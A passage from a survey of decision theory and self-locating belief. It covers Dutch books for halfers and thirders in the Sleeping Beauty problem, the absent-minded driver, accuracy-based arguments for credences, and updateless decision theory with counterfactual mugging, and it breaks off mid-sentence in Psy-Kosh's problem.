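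Conitzer's bookmaker, like Hitchcock's, can sleep and wake with Beauty, so he has no information that she lacks. The argument also works without memory loss. Conitzer describes two Beauties who think alike and share a bank account. The researchers wake one, the other or both, and the two can't communicate. If they follow EDT, they accept the same bets as the original Beauty and are sure to lose money. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when it falls on two people instead of one.

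An evidential theorist could stipulate that a choice is evidence only about choices made with exactly the same information. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer do this in a 2024 draft paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* With that stipulation, an evidential double halfer can do as well as the best plan made in advance. They find that Lewis's kind of halfer can suffer a sure loss under either theory, as can evidential thirders and causal double halfers. This supports Briggs's pairing. But a follower of EDT isn't free to stipulate what counts as evidence about her other choices, because that depends on the facts about her. If she knows that colour makes no difference to how she decides, EDT requires her to use that knowledge.

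### The absent-minded driver

The coloured rooms are a problem for one of the two recommended pairs, but the *absent-minded driver* problem supports both. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Yudkowsky's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* sets the payoffs at 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both.

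Any plan she makes before setting out must be the same for both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. She can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If the coin tells her to continue with probability p, the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3.

Suppose she has adopted this plan and reaches an exit. On 300 such trips she would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times. A thirder counts arrivals, and so gives a credence of 300/500, or 3/5, to this being the first exit. A halfer counts trips, and on a third of them the driver reaches only the first exit. On the other two thirds she reaches both, and the halfer splits the 2/3 credence in those trips equally between the exits. The first exit therefore gets 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3.

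A follower of CDT asks what would happen if she departed from the plan at this exit only. If this is the first exit and she continues, she has a 1/3 chance of exiting at the second and a 2/3 chance of driving past it, so continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

| | First exit | Second exit | Value with credence 3/5 in the first exit | Value with credence 2/3 in the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
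| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.67 |

A causal thirder finds the options equally good, so she has no reason to abandon her plan, but a causal halfer prefers to continue for certain. If the halfer keeps revising her plan until she has no reason to depart from it, she ends up continuing with a probability of about 0.74, and the plan is worth about 1.32 instead of 1.33.

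Followers of EDT treat the probability they choose at this exit as the one they use at both. An evidential halfer leaves the probabilities of the possible trips as they were before she set out, so she values each plan at 4p − 3p² and keeps p at 2/3. An evidential thirder counts a trip twice if it takes her to both exits, so she maximises

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

and continues with a probability of only about 0.53. Judged in advance, her plan is worth about 1.28. So the two pairs that Briggs recommends keep the best plan, and the other two depart from it.

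Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the apparent paradox arises only for thirders. On reaching an exit, a thirder expects 1.6 from a plan that she valued at 4/3 when she set out, although she has learned nothing unexpected. A halfer who evaluates the plan as a whole still expects 4/3. But being a halfer doesn't help a driver who follows CDT and evaluates only her present act. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different considerations when planning and when acting, but deny that this makes her inconsistent. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly concludes that she only appears to be in danger of going back on her plan.

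### What the general theorems guarantee

Thirder credences suit CDT in the driver's case for a reason that applies more widely. Suppose she considers raising p slightly. Before she sets out, this changes the value of her plan at a rate of 4 − 6p. At an exit, continuing instead of exiting gains her 4 − 3p if it is the first and loses her 3 if it is the second. She expects to reach the first exit once and the second p times, so weighting these differences by expected arrivals gives

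1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p

which is the same number. A thirder's credences are proportional to the expected arrivals. A causal thirder is therefore tempted to depart from a plan only when a small change would have improved it in advance.

Jessica Taylor proved a general version in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. SIA is the *self-indication assumption*, which extends thirding to other cases by weighting each situation according to how often one expects to be in it. Taylor assumes that the agent acts only on her current observation, with no memory of earlier ones, and that the expected number of steps is finite. Under these conditions, a causal theorist who uses the self-indication assumption never has a reason to depart from a policy that is best in advance. The result can cover Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent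 and we treat the copy's choice as one of hers.

But the converse fails, because such an agent can also stick with a bad policy. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, the best plan is always to continue. Yet if she is sure that she always exits, she is also sure that she is at the first exit. Continuing would take her to the second, where she would exit and get 0, so she exits now and gets 1. Her credence is correct given her policy, but CDT gives her no reason to change that policy.

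*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that a causal thirder has no reason to change her action at any point if and only if her strategy meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for maximising expected utility in advance. These are the standard conditions for a maximum under constraints, but strategies that are not the best can also satisfy them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game with imperfect recall has at least one such strategy, so a causal thirder always has a plan she can stick to, though there may be better ones. Finding the best of these plans is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

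The 2023 paper's definition of a stable plan for evidential double halfers also stipulates what the agent assumes when she considers a new strategy for one set of situations that she can't tell apart. She assumes that she uses it throughout that set and keeps her old strategy everywhere else. The coloured rooms example casts doubt on this stipulation.

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of cases, the *additive* versions of Sleeping Beauty. A version is additive if it meets two conditions. First, Beauty's acts don't affect how many times she wakes up or what she knows on waking. Second, the difference that an act makes to her total payoff doesn't depend on her other acts. In every additive version, a causal thirder maximises her expected total payoff as judged in advance. She is therefore immune to any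 Dutch book that meets these conditions, provided she knows the arrangement and gets the same offer at wakings she can't tell apart. The driver's problem isn't additive, because taking the first exit prevents her from reaching the second.

A causal halfer can fail in an additive game. Suppose Beauty presses a button at each waking. After heads, Left pays 3 and Right pays nothing. After tails, Right pays 2 each time and Left pays nothing. A causal halfer values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. In advance, though, always pressing Left is worth 1.5 and always pressing Right is worth 1/2 × 4, or 2. An evidential halfer correctly presses Right. If Left paid 5 after heads, always pressing Left would be better in advance, at 2.5 against 2, but an evidential thirder would value Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3 and press Right.

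### Bad results from correct credences

Outside additive games, a halfer sometimes does better under CDT. In James Shaw's *Waking Game* (2013), the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and four times after tails, and she presses Left or Right each time. After heads, she gets $400 for Left and $200 for Right. After tails, the payment depends on all four presses. She gets $100 if they are all Left and $200 if they are all Right. If they are mixed, she gets $200 if Monday's press was Left and $100 if it was Right.

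Beauty assumes that she does the same thing on all the other days, whatever she does now. Her expected payments are then:

| | Left now, Left on other days | Right now, Left on other days | Left now, Right on other days | Right now, Right on other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | $160 | $180 | $180 | $200 |
| Causal halfer | $250 | $187.50 | $262.50 | $200 |

The thirder presses Right, no matter what she thinks she does on the other days, and gets $200. The halfer always presses Left, which pays $250 on average.

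Conitzer argues that Shaw's game tells us little about credence, because a Beauty with undisputed credences can fail in the same way. In his game *Three Awakenings*, there is no coin toss. Beauty wakes up three times and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she presses Left on the other two days, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both of them, pressing it now raises her payment from nothing to $100. A follower of CDT therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have given her $200. Her credence that it is Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday is 1/3 each. She has trouble coordinating with herself on days she can't remember or influence.

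He then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads, Beauty plays Three Awakenings, and after tails, she gets $100 for each time she presses Left. She wakes up three times either way, so her credence in heads should be 0.99. A follower of CDT with that credence expects to gain 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $100, or $98, by pressing Right, so she presses it every time and averages $99. Someone with the plainly wrong credence of 0.01 in heads would press Left every time and average $201, more than twice as much.

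Causal thirders can also face a Dutch book when payoffs aren't additive. In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) constructs one for a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. He blames CDT for letting an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes she knows are impossible. For example, the driver who always exits rejects continuing because she would then take the second exit, although she is sure she does the same thing at both exits. However, CDT doesn't force the loss in Korzukhin's case, because a causal thirder who deliberates step by step may settle on either accepting or rejecting the bets.

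Together with the earlier results, this leaves none of the four pairs safe in every case:

| Pair | Dutch book | What the book relies on |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | Hitchcock | A bet that repeats after tails |
| EDT with thirding | Briggs | A bet that repeats after tails |
| CDT with thirding | Korzukhin | Acts whose payoffs depend on her acts at other wakings |
| EDT with halfing | Conitzer | A choice that is evidence about wakings with different information |

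Korzukhin combines his Dutch book with Briggs's to argue for halfing, since thirders can lose under either CDT or EDT. But one could combine Hitchcock's Dutch book with Conitzer's to argue for thirding, since halfers can also lose under either theory. Korzukhin also combines his Dutch book with Hitchcock's to argue against CDT, and one could combine Briggs's with Conitzer's to argue against EDT in the same way.

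Pairing CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing still has an advantage. The Dutch books against the other two pairs work in the original problem with a single repeated bet, while Korzukhin's and Conitzer's need more elaborate arrangements. That is a good reason to prefer these pairs as guides to betting, but a much weaker reason to think either credence is correct.

### Good bets from a doubtful credence

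Someone can bet well with a credence that is hard to defend. In Conitzer's (2015) *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is seeing. Suppose she sees heads. The obvious credence that the two coins landed the same way is 1/2, since seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. But under the Halfer Rule, she rules out only the world with two tails. Three equally likely worlds remain and the coins match in one of them, so her credence is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw tails.

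On Sunday, a follower of the Halfer Rule has a credence of 1/2 that the coins match, but she is certain that her credence will be 1/3 when she wakes up and sees a coin. If the researchers then tell her the day, her credence returns to 1/2, as she knew it would. The *Reflection Principle*, one of the main reasons people give for halfing, says that someone who is certain of her future credence should adopt it now. The Halfer Rule violates this principle even while Beauty is awake and has lost no memories.

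Now let someone offer her a bet, each time she wakes up, that gains her x if the coins match and y if they don't. Suppose she follows EDT and treats her choice as evidence only about wakings on which she sees the same thing. If both coins landed heads, she makes the same choice on both days, so

V(accept) = 1/3 × 2x + 2/3 × y = 2/3 × (x + y)

She accepts the bet if x + y is positive, just as someone with a credence of 1/2 would. Her bets are faultless, but they can't justify her credence of 1/3.

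It is also possible to choose a credence so that a decision theory gives a particular result. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that someone facing Newcomb's problem may be inside a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. Suppose her credence in this is 1/2 and she cares about the money the real chooser will get. If she is in the simulation, one-boxing causes the real box to contain $1,000,000. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. CDT then favours one-boxing by

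1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

If the predictor runs such simulations, this credence is based on evidence, and a follower of EDT should share it. If the predictor just reads a questionnaire, a CDT follower's only reason to think she is in a simulation is that thinking so would make her richer.

Conitzer suggests separating the credence from the decision theory by considering a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. In an additive game, she can ignore what she does on other days, and any evidence her choice gives her about it. CDT and EDT then give her the same advice, so an observer could learn her credence in heads from the odds she accepts, but not whether that credence is right. She doesn't care about her total for the week, so a poor total would be no objection to her bets. To judge whether she bets well on each occasion,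 the observer would have to decide whether to count wakings or tosses, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

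## Choosing a credence for its accuracy

Betting arguments evaluate a credence by the money a person would win or lose by acting on it. Evaluating it by how close it comes to the truth seems more direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a family of arguments that do this, inspired by the utility-based arguments of ordinary decision theory. The person still looks for the best means to a goal, but the goal is accuracy. If she needs a decision theory to choose the means, that theory might affect what she believes.

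### Scoring a belief about a coin

The usual measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A woman with a credence of 0.6 in heads scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the coin lands heads, and 0.6², or 0.36, if it lands tails.

She can't know her score before she sees the coin, but she can calculate what to expect. If the coin is fair, the expected score of a credence x is

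1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x² = 1/4 + (x − 1/2)²

which is lowest when x is 1/2. A credence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.26, and certainty of heads has one of 0.5. For a coin whose chance of heads is c, the expected score is c(1 − c) + (x − c)². The first term depends only on the coin, so she can do no better than to match her credence to the chance.

Her decision theory makes no difference here. Adopting a credence of 1/2 doesn't affect how an ordinary coin lands and isn't evidence about how it lands, and the flip doesn't depend on her decision procedure's output. Followers of CDT, EDT and TDT therefore all minimise the same sum.

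The choice of measure matters more. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, compare the Brier score with the plain distance between credence and truth. In their example, a coin lands heads 2/3 of the time. The expected distance is then

2/3 × (1 − x) + 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x/3

which is lowest when x is 1. Someone who knew that the chance was 2/3 would do best to be certain of heads. Under the Brier score, she does best with a credence of 2/3. A scoring rule is *proper* if it never gives people a reason to move away from the credences they already have. The Brier score is proper, and the plain distance isn't.

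### Total and average inaccuracy

Beauty is harder to score, because she has one waking belief about the coin after heads and two after tails. Suppose her credence in heads is x at every waking. If she wants to minimise her expected *total* inaccuracy, she adds up the two scores after tails:

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × (x² + x²)

The slope of this expression is 3x − 1, so it is lowest when x is 1/3. If she wants to minimise her expected *average* inaccuracy, she divides the sum for tails by two:

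1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × (x² + x²)/2

The slope is now 2x − 1, and the best credence is 1/2. Kierland and Monton give the scores for both answers:

| Credence in heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

According to *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, the result holds for every strictly proper scoring rule.

Those who favour the total can say that Beauty should care about each of her beliefs, and after tails she has two to get right. Those who favour the average can reply that she should care only about the belief she has now. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, the average is her best guess at how inaccurate that belief is. Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive, and they conclude that both goals and both credences are permissible. In a footnote, they compare this to the split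 between one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, both goals lead to a credence of 1/2, not the 2/3 that Lewis defended.

Kierland and Monton are less neutral about a variant in which God creates a duplicate of Beauty, on a duplicate planet, if the coin lands tails. Minimising total inaccuracy over both people would again give 1/3, and with 999 duplicates it would give 1/1000. They favour minimising the average instead, because a person forming her own beliefs needn't care how inaccurate other people's are. They also worry that, by the reasoning behind 1/3, someone with a tiny credence that the world keeps splitting into billions of copies would become nearly certain of it as the supposed copies multiplied. But if Beauty may ignore a duplicate who shares all her evidence, it isn't obvious why she may count a waking that she can neither remember nor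 influence.

*Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* disputes the link between average accuracy and a credence of 1/2. It argues that halfing is *dominated* in average accuracy, meaning that some rival does better in every case compared, and that thirding isn't. This argument needs a stronger dominance principle than one that compares only heads and tails, because any credence below 1/2 does worse than 1/2 after heads and any credence above it does worse after tails. A halfer may reject the stronger principle.

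### Does decision theory choose between them?

Briggs thinks that a person's decision theory settles which measure she should use. Briggs first revises the definition of expected inaccuracy. Kierland and Monton weighted the possible scores by objective chances, but a person may not know the chances, or may have inadmissible evidence. Briggs instead weights the scores by the person's credences about which world is actual, which for Beauty are 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.

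Briggs then extends the idea behind proper scoring rules to ways of combining scores. Like a bad scoring rule, a bad way of combining scores could reward someone for a credence that her evidence doesn't support. Being accurate at one waking doesn't cause Beauty to be accurate at the other, so in causal terms each waking should count for the same amount. If she averaged her scores, each tails waking would count for less, and she would gain by having too low a credence in tails. A follower of CDT should therefore minimise her total inaccuracy, which leads to a credence of 1/3 in heads.

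For a follower of EDT, accuracy at one tails waking is decisive evidence of equal accuracy at the other. Evaluating a credence at one tails waking therefore already takes the other into account, and adding up the scores would reward too high a credence in tails. A follower of EDT should instead minimise the average score, which gives each *world* the same weight however many wakings it contains. That leads to a credence of 1/2. Briggs shows that, for any number of worlds and wakings, minimising the total always gives the Thirder Rule and minimising the average always gives the Halfer Rule. The Dutch books supported the same pairing of CDT with the Thirder Rule and EDT with the Halfer Rule.

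The argument is weaker than it looks, because each measure already weights the wakings in proportion to one side's credences. The total gives each of the three wakings a weight of 1/2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become the thirder's credences of 1/3 each. The average gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the halfer's credences. A halfer who follows CDT can agree that her present belief doesn't affect the accuracy of any other. She counts only her present inaccuracy, weights it by her own credences about which waking this is, and finds that her best credence in heads is 1/2. Similarly, a thirder who follows EDT can average the scores within each world to avoid double counting. If she gives heads a weight of 1/3, her best credence is still 1/3.

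Asking Beauty on Sunday doesn't help either. A policy she adopts then would affect every waking, so followers of CDT and EDT would calculate the same total and the same average. They would still have to decide which of the two to care about.

Briggs anticipates the complaint that this approach mixes practical with epistemic rationality, and replies that the standard arguments for having probabilistic credences do the same. Dutch book arguments concern losses, representation theorems concern preferences, and scoring rules require a view about the best means to accuracy. Briggs describes those arguments fairly, but for an ordinary coin, every theory of the best means leads to the same credence. Someone can therefore accept the arguments without having to let a dispute about Newcomb's problem change her beliefs.

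### Beauty's credence on Wednesday

*The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Schwarz 2025) asks how confident of heads Beauty should be when she wakes up on Wednesday, after the experiment. The question came from Kenny Easwaran, and the intuitive answer is 1/2. Schwarz is a halfer who judges a way of updating by the expected accuracy of the beliefs it produces. His account seemed to imply 2/3, because he had compared Beauty to a traveller who splits into two people if the coin lands tails. If only one of the two survives the following night, a traveller who wakes up again has some evidence of heads. Schwarz now rejects this part of the comparison, because Beauty was certain to wake up on Wednesday however the coin landed.

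He considers what credence Beauty should plan to have after her next sleep. Suppose she is about to go to sleep and doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. After heads, she will carry her plan through to Wednesday. After tails, the drug erases Monday's plan, and only Tuesday's takes effect. If she follows EDT, she expects to make the same plan on both days, so she is certain that the credence she plans now will be her credence on Wednesday. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so a credence of 1/2 minimises her expected inaccuracy.

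For CDT, Schwarz uses a bet as an analogy. A man gives a credence of 1/2 to H and 1/4 each to T1 and T2. He can pay x dollars for a deal that returns $1 if H is true. If T2 is true, he loses the x dollars, but if T1 is true, he loses whatever his twin paid in the same situation. Where the twin paid y dollars, the expected payoff is

1/2 × (1 − x) − x/4 − y/4 = 1/2 − 3x/4 − y/4

If he is sure that his twin paid $1, he should pay at most 1/3 of a dollar, and if he is sure that his twin paid nothing, he should pay at most 2/3. The only price both could settle on is 1/2. This suggests that CDT also gives Beauty a Wednesday credence of 1/2, but Schwarz says he isn't sure how to show this directly.

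In fact, a direct calculation with the Brier score seems to give a different answer. Let x be the credence Beauty plans now and y the credence she would plan on Tuesday if today is Monday and the coin landed tails. A halfer's expected inaccuracy on Wednesday is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/4 × x² + 1/4 × y²

A follower of CDT treats y as fixed, so her best plan is 2/3, whatever y is. The analogy fails because the man can refuse the deal and so avoid paying his twin's price. Beauty can't refuse to have a credence on Wednesday. A thirder replaces the three weights with 1/3 each, and a follower of EDT sets y equal to x. The four pairs then make these plans:

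| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Only the two pairs that Briggs recommends return Beauty to a credence of 1/2. But she doesn't need a plan to reach that credence, because on Wednesday she knows that the coin was fair and that she would be awake whichever way it landed. A halfer who follows CDT should doubt that choosing Wednesday's credence the night before is a good way to form a belief.

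### A coin that depends on a predicted credence

So far, nobody's credence has made a difference to the coin. Now suppose that a predictor foresees what a woman's credence in heads will be. If the predictor foresees a credence of x, he sets the chance of heads to 1 − x/2. He is always right, he has finished before she forms her belief, and she knows all this. Her expected inaccuracy is different for different credences:

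| Her credence | Chance of heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.250 |
| 5/8 | 11/16 | 0.219 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
| 3/4 | 5/8 | 0.250 |

If she follows CDT and chooses her credence as she would choose an act, she treats the chance as already fixed. The best credence is whatever she expects the chance to be. If she expects to end up at 1/2, the chance is probably 3/4, so 3/4 looks better. But if she expects to end up at 3/4, the chance is probably 5/8. Her revisions get smaller each time, and like the man in Damascus she settles where she has no reason to move:

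x = 1 − x/2

so x is 2/3, and the chance is 2/3 as well.

If she follows EDT, she treats each credence as evidence about the chance and minimises

(1 − x/2) × (1 − x)² + x/2 × x² = 1 − 5x/2 + 2x²

This is lowest at x = 5/8, where the chance of heads is 11/16, so her credence is too low by 1/16. She accepts this error because a coin with a chance of 11/16 is a little more predictable than one with a chance of 2/3. A follower of TDT would also choose 5/8 if the predictor works by running her reasoning.

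Here two people with the same evidence should apparently have different credences because they follow different decision theories, so the normative claim seems to be true. But the follower of EDT breaks the Principal Principle. She knows her own credence and the predictor's rule, so she knows that the chance is 11/16. Her evidence bears on the coin only through its chance, so it is admissible, and by that principle her credence should be 11/16. If she also bets by her credence of 5/8, she will sell for 65 cents a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Given the chance she knows, she should expect to lose 3.75 cents.

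CDT avoids this result only because the predictor acts first. If a machine scanned her brain after she had formed her belief and then set the chance by the same rule, her credence would influence the coin, and CDT would also recommend 5/8.

Choosing a credence for its accuracy can even make it rational to break the rules of probability. Suppose the predictor makes the coin land heads if he foresees a credence of 1 in heads and 0.1 in tails, and otherwise tosses it fairly. These credences sum to more than 1, but their total Brier score is only 0.01. With any other credences, the toss is fair and the best total score she can expect is 1/2. The usual accuracy arguments for obeying the probability calculus hold the truth fixed while comparing credences. Ordinary decision theorists don't hold the state of the world fixed when an act affects it, so anyone who wants to keep those arguments needs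 a reason to treat beliefs differently.

### Are beliefs like acts?

Hilary Greaves pressed this problem in 2013. In her best-known case, Emily is walking in a garden and plainly sees a child in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten has a chance of 1/2 of coming out, and she can do no better than a credence of 1/2 about each. If she gets herself to deny what she sees, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will. Adding up the Brier scores for all eleven propositions gives an expected total of

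(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2) × (1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 3x²/2

which is 2.5 when x is 1 and only 1 when x is 0. By denying the child in front of her, she gives up one truth and gains ten. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe" and argues that anyone who makes accuracy the goal of belief will have to recommend taking it. Because Emily's credence influences the children, switching from EDT to CDT doesn't help.

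Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that evaluating Emily's act of *coming to have* a credence is different from evaluating the credence itself. They use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Acts are good if they change the world to fit what someone wants, while beliefs are good if they fit the world as it is, so a belief is no better for having made itself true.

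Emily should let the chances vary with the act when she compares acts of adopting a credence, and if she cares only about accuracy, she should take the bribe. To compare the credences themselves, she should hold her view of the world fixed and ask which credence comes closest to it. She knows that there is a child in front of her, whatever credence she has, so she should consider a credence of 1 the most accurate. Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe would be an effective way to gain accuracy but would leave her with an irrational belief.

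We can apply their test to the predicted coin. A woman with a credence of 5/8 knows the chance is 11/16. Holding that chance fixed, she should think 11/16 is a more accurate credence than her own. She would prefer the credence she already has only if it were 2/3. The test uses neither EDT nor CDT, so followers of either theory should find fault with 5/8.

The test doesn't always single out one credence. Greaves also describes Bob, who is about to jump over a chasm and whose chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If we evaluate his credence x as an act, certainty either way is best, because his expected inaccuracy is x(1 − x). If we evaluate it as a state, every credence passes, since each matches the chance it produces. In another of her cases, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. At 0.3 she should prefer 0.7, and at 0.7 she should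 prefer 0.3, so only 1/2 gives her no reason to switch. Konek and Levinstein don't think it follows that accuracy simply recommends 1/2, because someone at 0.3 would rather be at 0.7.

Konek and Levinstein admit that, in one sense, their theory gives conflicting advice in such cases, because a person can't both perform the best act and occupy the state she thinks best. They hold that epistemology concerns the state. Someone who wants a theory to tell her how to arrive at a belief will find this unsatisfying, especially in Bob's case. But their view gives a follower of EDT a principled way to avoid a credence of 5/8. She can use EDT to decide whether to take a pill that would give her that credence, and still think it the wrong credence to have.

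## Timeless and updateless theories: whether to update on the coin

When a follower of TDT sees a coin land tails, she first revises her credences and then asks which result of her decision procedure would be best. A follower of UDT compares *policies*. A policy assigns an act to each thing she might observe. She picks the policy that was best by her prior credences and then does whatever it assigns to what she has actually observed. Let P be her credences before the observation e, and let w stand for a possible world. The two theories rank her options by

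T(A) = Σ P(O | e, and my decision procedure returns A) · u(O)

W(policy) = Σ P(w) · u(what the policy leads to in w)

Usually this makes no difference. Suppose the payoff in each world depends only on what she does in that world. If we group the worlds by what she would observe in them, the value of a policy becomes

W(policy) = Σ P(e) · (expected utility of the act it assigns to e, by credences updated on e)

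so the best policy is the one whose acts are all best by the updated credences. For example, suppose a woman can look at a coin before deciding whether to pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. The best policy is to buy after heads and decline after tails. It is worth 1/2 × $60, or $30, in advance, and a follower of TDT acts the same way.

The theories can disagree when the payoff in one world depends on what she would do in another. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant separates the question of updating from whether a person should think of herself as a physical object or an algorithm, and from whether she should compare options by evidence or by something like causation. Demski thinks that TDT already lets her see herself as choosing a whole policy and lacks only the updateless part. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for a case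 that separates people who evaluate policies after updating from those who do so before, Demski offers counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, the trustworthy predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks a woman for $100. Omega says it would have given her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if Omega had predicted that she would pay after tails.

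| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is someone who pays after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| She is someone who refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She hears about the deal only after the toss, so she had no chance to commit beforehand, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so even if quantum physics implies many parallel worlds, the coin landed tails in nearly all of them.

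A follower of CDT refuses, because paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. A follower of EDT also refuses, because given that the coin landed tails, paying is no evidence that she will receive $10,000. Sources disagree about TDT. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes its answer as seemingly undefined, while the *MIRI/OP exchange* says that TDT refuses and gives this as the reason UDT superseded it. A follower of TDT does refuse if she updates on the coin first. The result of her decision procedure determines what Omega would have done after heads, but she now gives heads a probability of 0. A follower of UDT weights both columns by 1/2 and pays.

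She pays even though she is certain that the coin landed tails. Suppose a bystander offers her, for one cent, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. A policy of buying this ticket after seeing tails costs her a cent in the tails world and changes nothing in the heads world, where nobody makes the offer. The policy is worth −0.5 cents in advance, so she declines, as she would at any price above zero. If she had any doubt about tails, she would buy the ticket at some price above zero. The 1/2 in her calculation is the credence she had before the toss. She still uses it to weigh what her policy does in each world, although she now knows which world she is in.

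It is debatable whether she should pay. One commenter on Nesov's post objects that the coin has already landed, so handing over $100 can't raise her chance of getting $10,000. Another replies that before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays, and that being such a person means paying when tails comes up. A follower of CDT can agree that it would have been worth committing herself before the toss, for example through a contract Nesov describes, under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega. But she made no such contract, and CDT gives her no reason to act as if she had.

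A symmetrical version makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays her $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. A follower of EDT might pay here too, if she treats her choice after heads as evidence of what she would have done after tails. These outcomes support paying in the symmetrical game, but they only weakly support paying in the original, where the woman who pays after tails is $100 worse off.

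The payer must also care about a world she knows isn't hers. If she values only what happens in worlds that fit her observations, she gives the $10,000 no weight. The policy of paying is then worth −$50, and under UDT she should refuse. Changing her values has the same effect on her choice here as updating her credences would, so an observer couldn't tell from her refusal which was responsible.

### Which prior?

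UDT also needs a prior, and the choice of prior can change which policy it recommends. A commenter on Nesov's post invents a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. A box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before the box is opened, the policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

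Suppose a woman's prior gave the two predictors equal probability, and she then meets Omega. By that prior, refusing had an expected value of $5,000 and paying had one of $2,475, so under UDT she should refuse. UDT doesn't update, so she can't ignore No-mega because Omega has turned up, even though that seems natural. A defender of UDT can reply that she never had reason to think No-mega as likely as Omega. That may be true, but her choice still depends on the prior probability she gave to a predictor she has never met.

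Demski calls the question "which prior?" a basic problem with UDT and wonders whether realistic agents have a prior, or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. With a logical coin, the prior must also leave out a fact that anyone could calculate. Demski has at times thought that updatelessness is doomed and that we need another way to arrive at paying Omega.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

A puzzle from a commenter called Psy-Kosh raises the same conflict with no predictor and no counterfactual payment. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them at random becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives:

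| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | – | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a policy beforehand, they would choose nay. A policy of yea is worth 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $1,000, or $550, and nay is worth $700.

One of them, Alice, then learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her credence in tails should be

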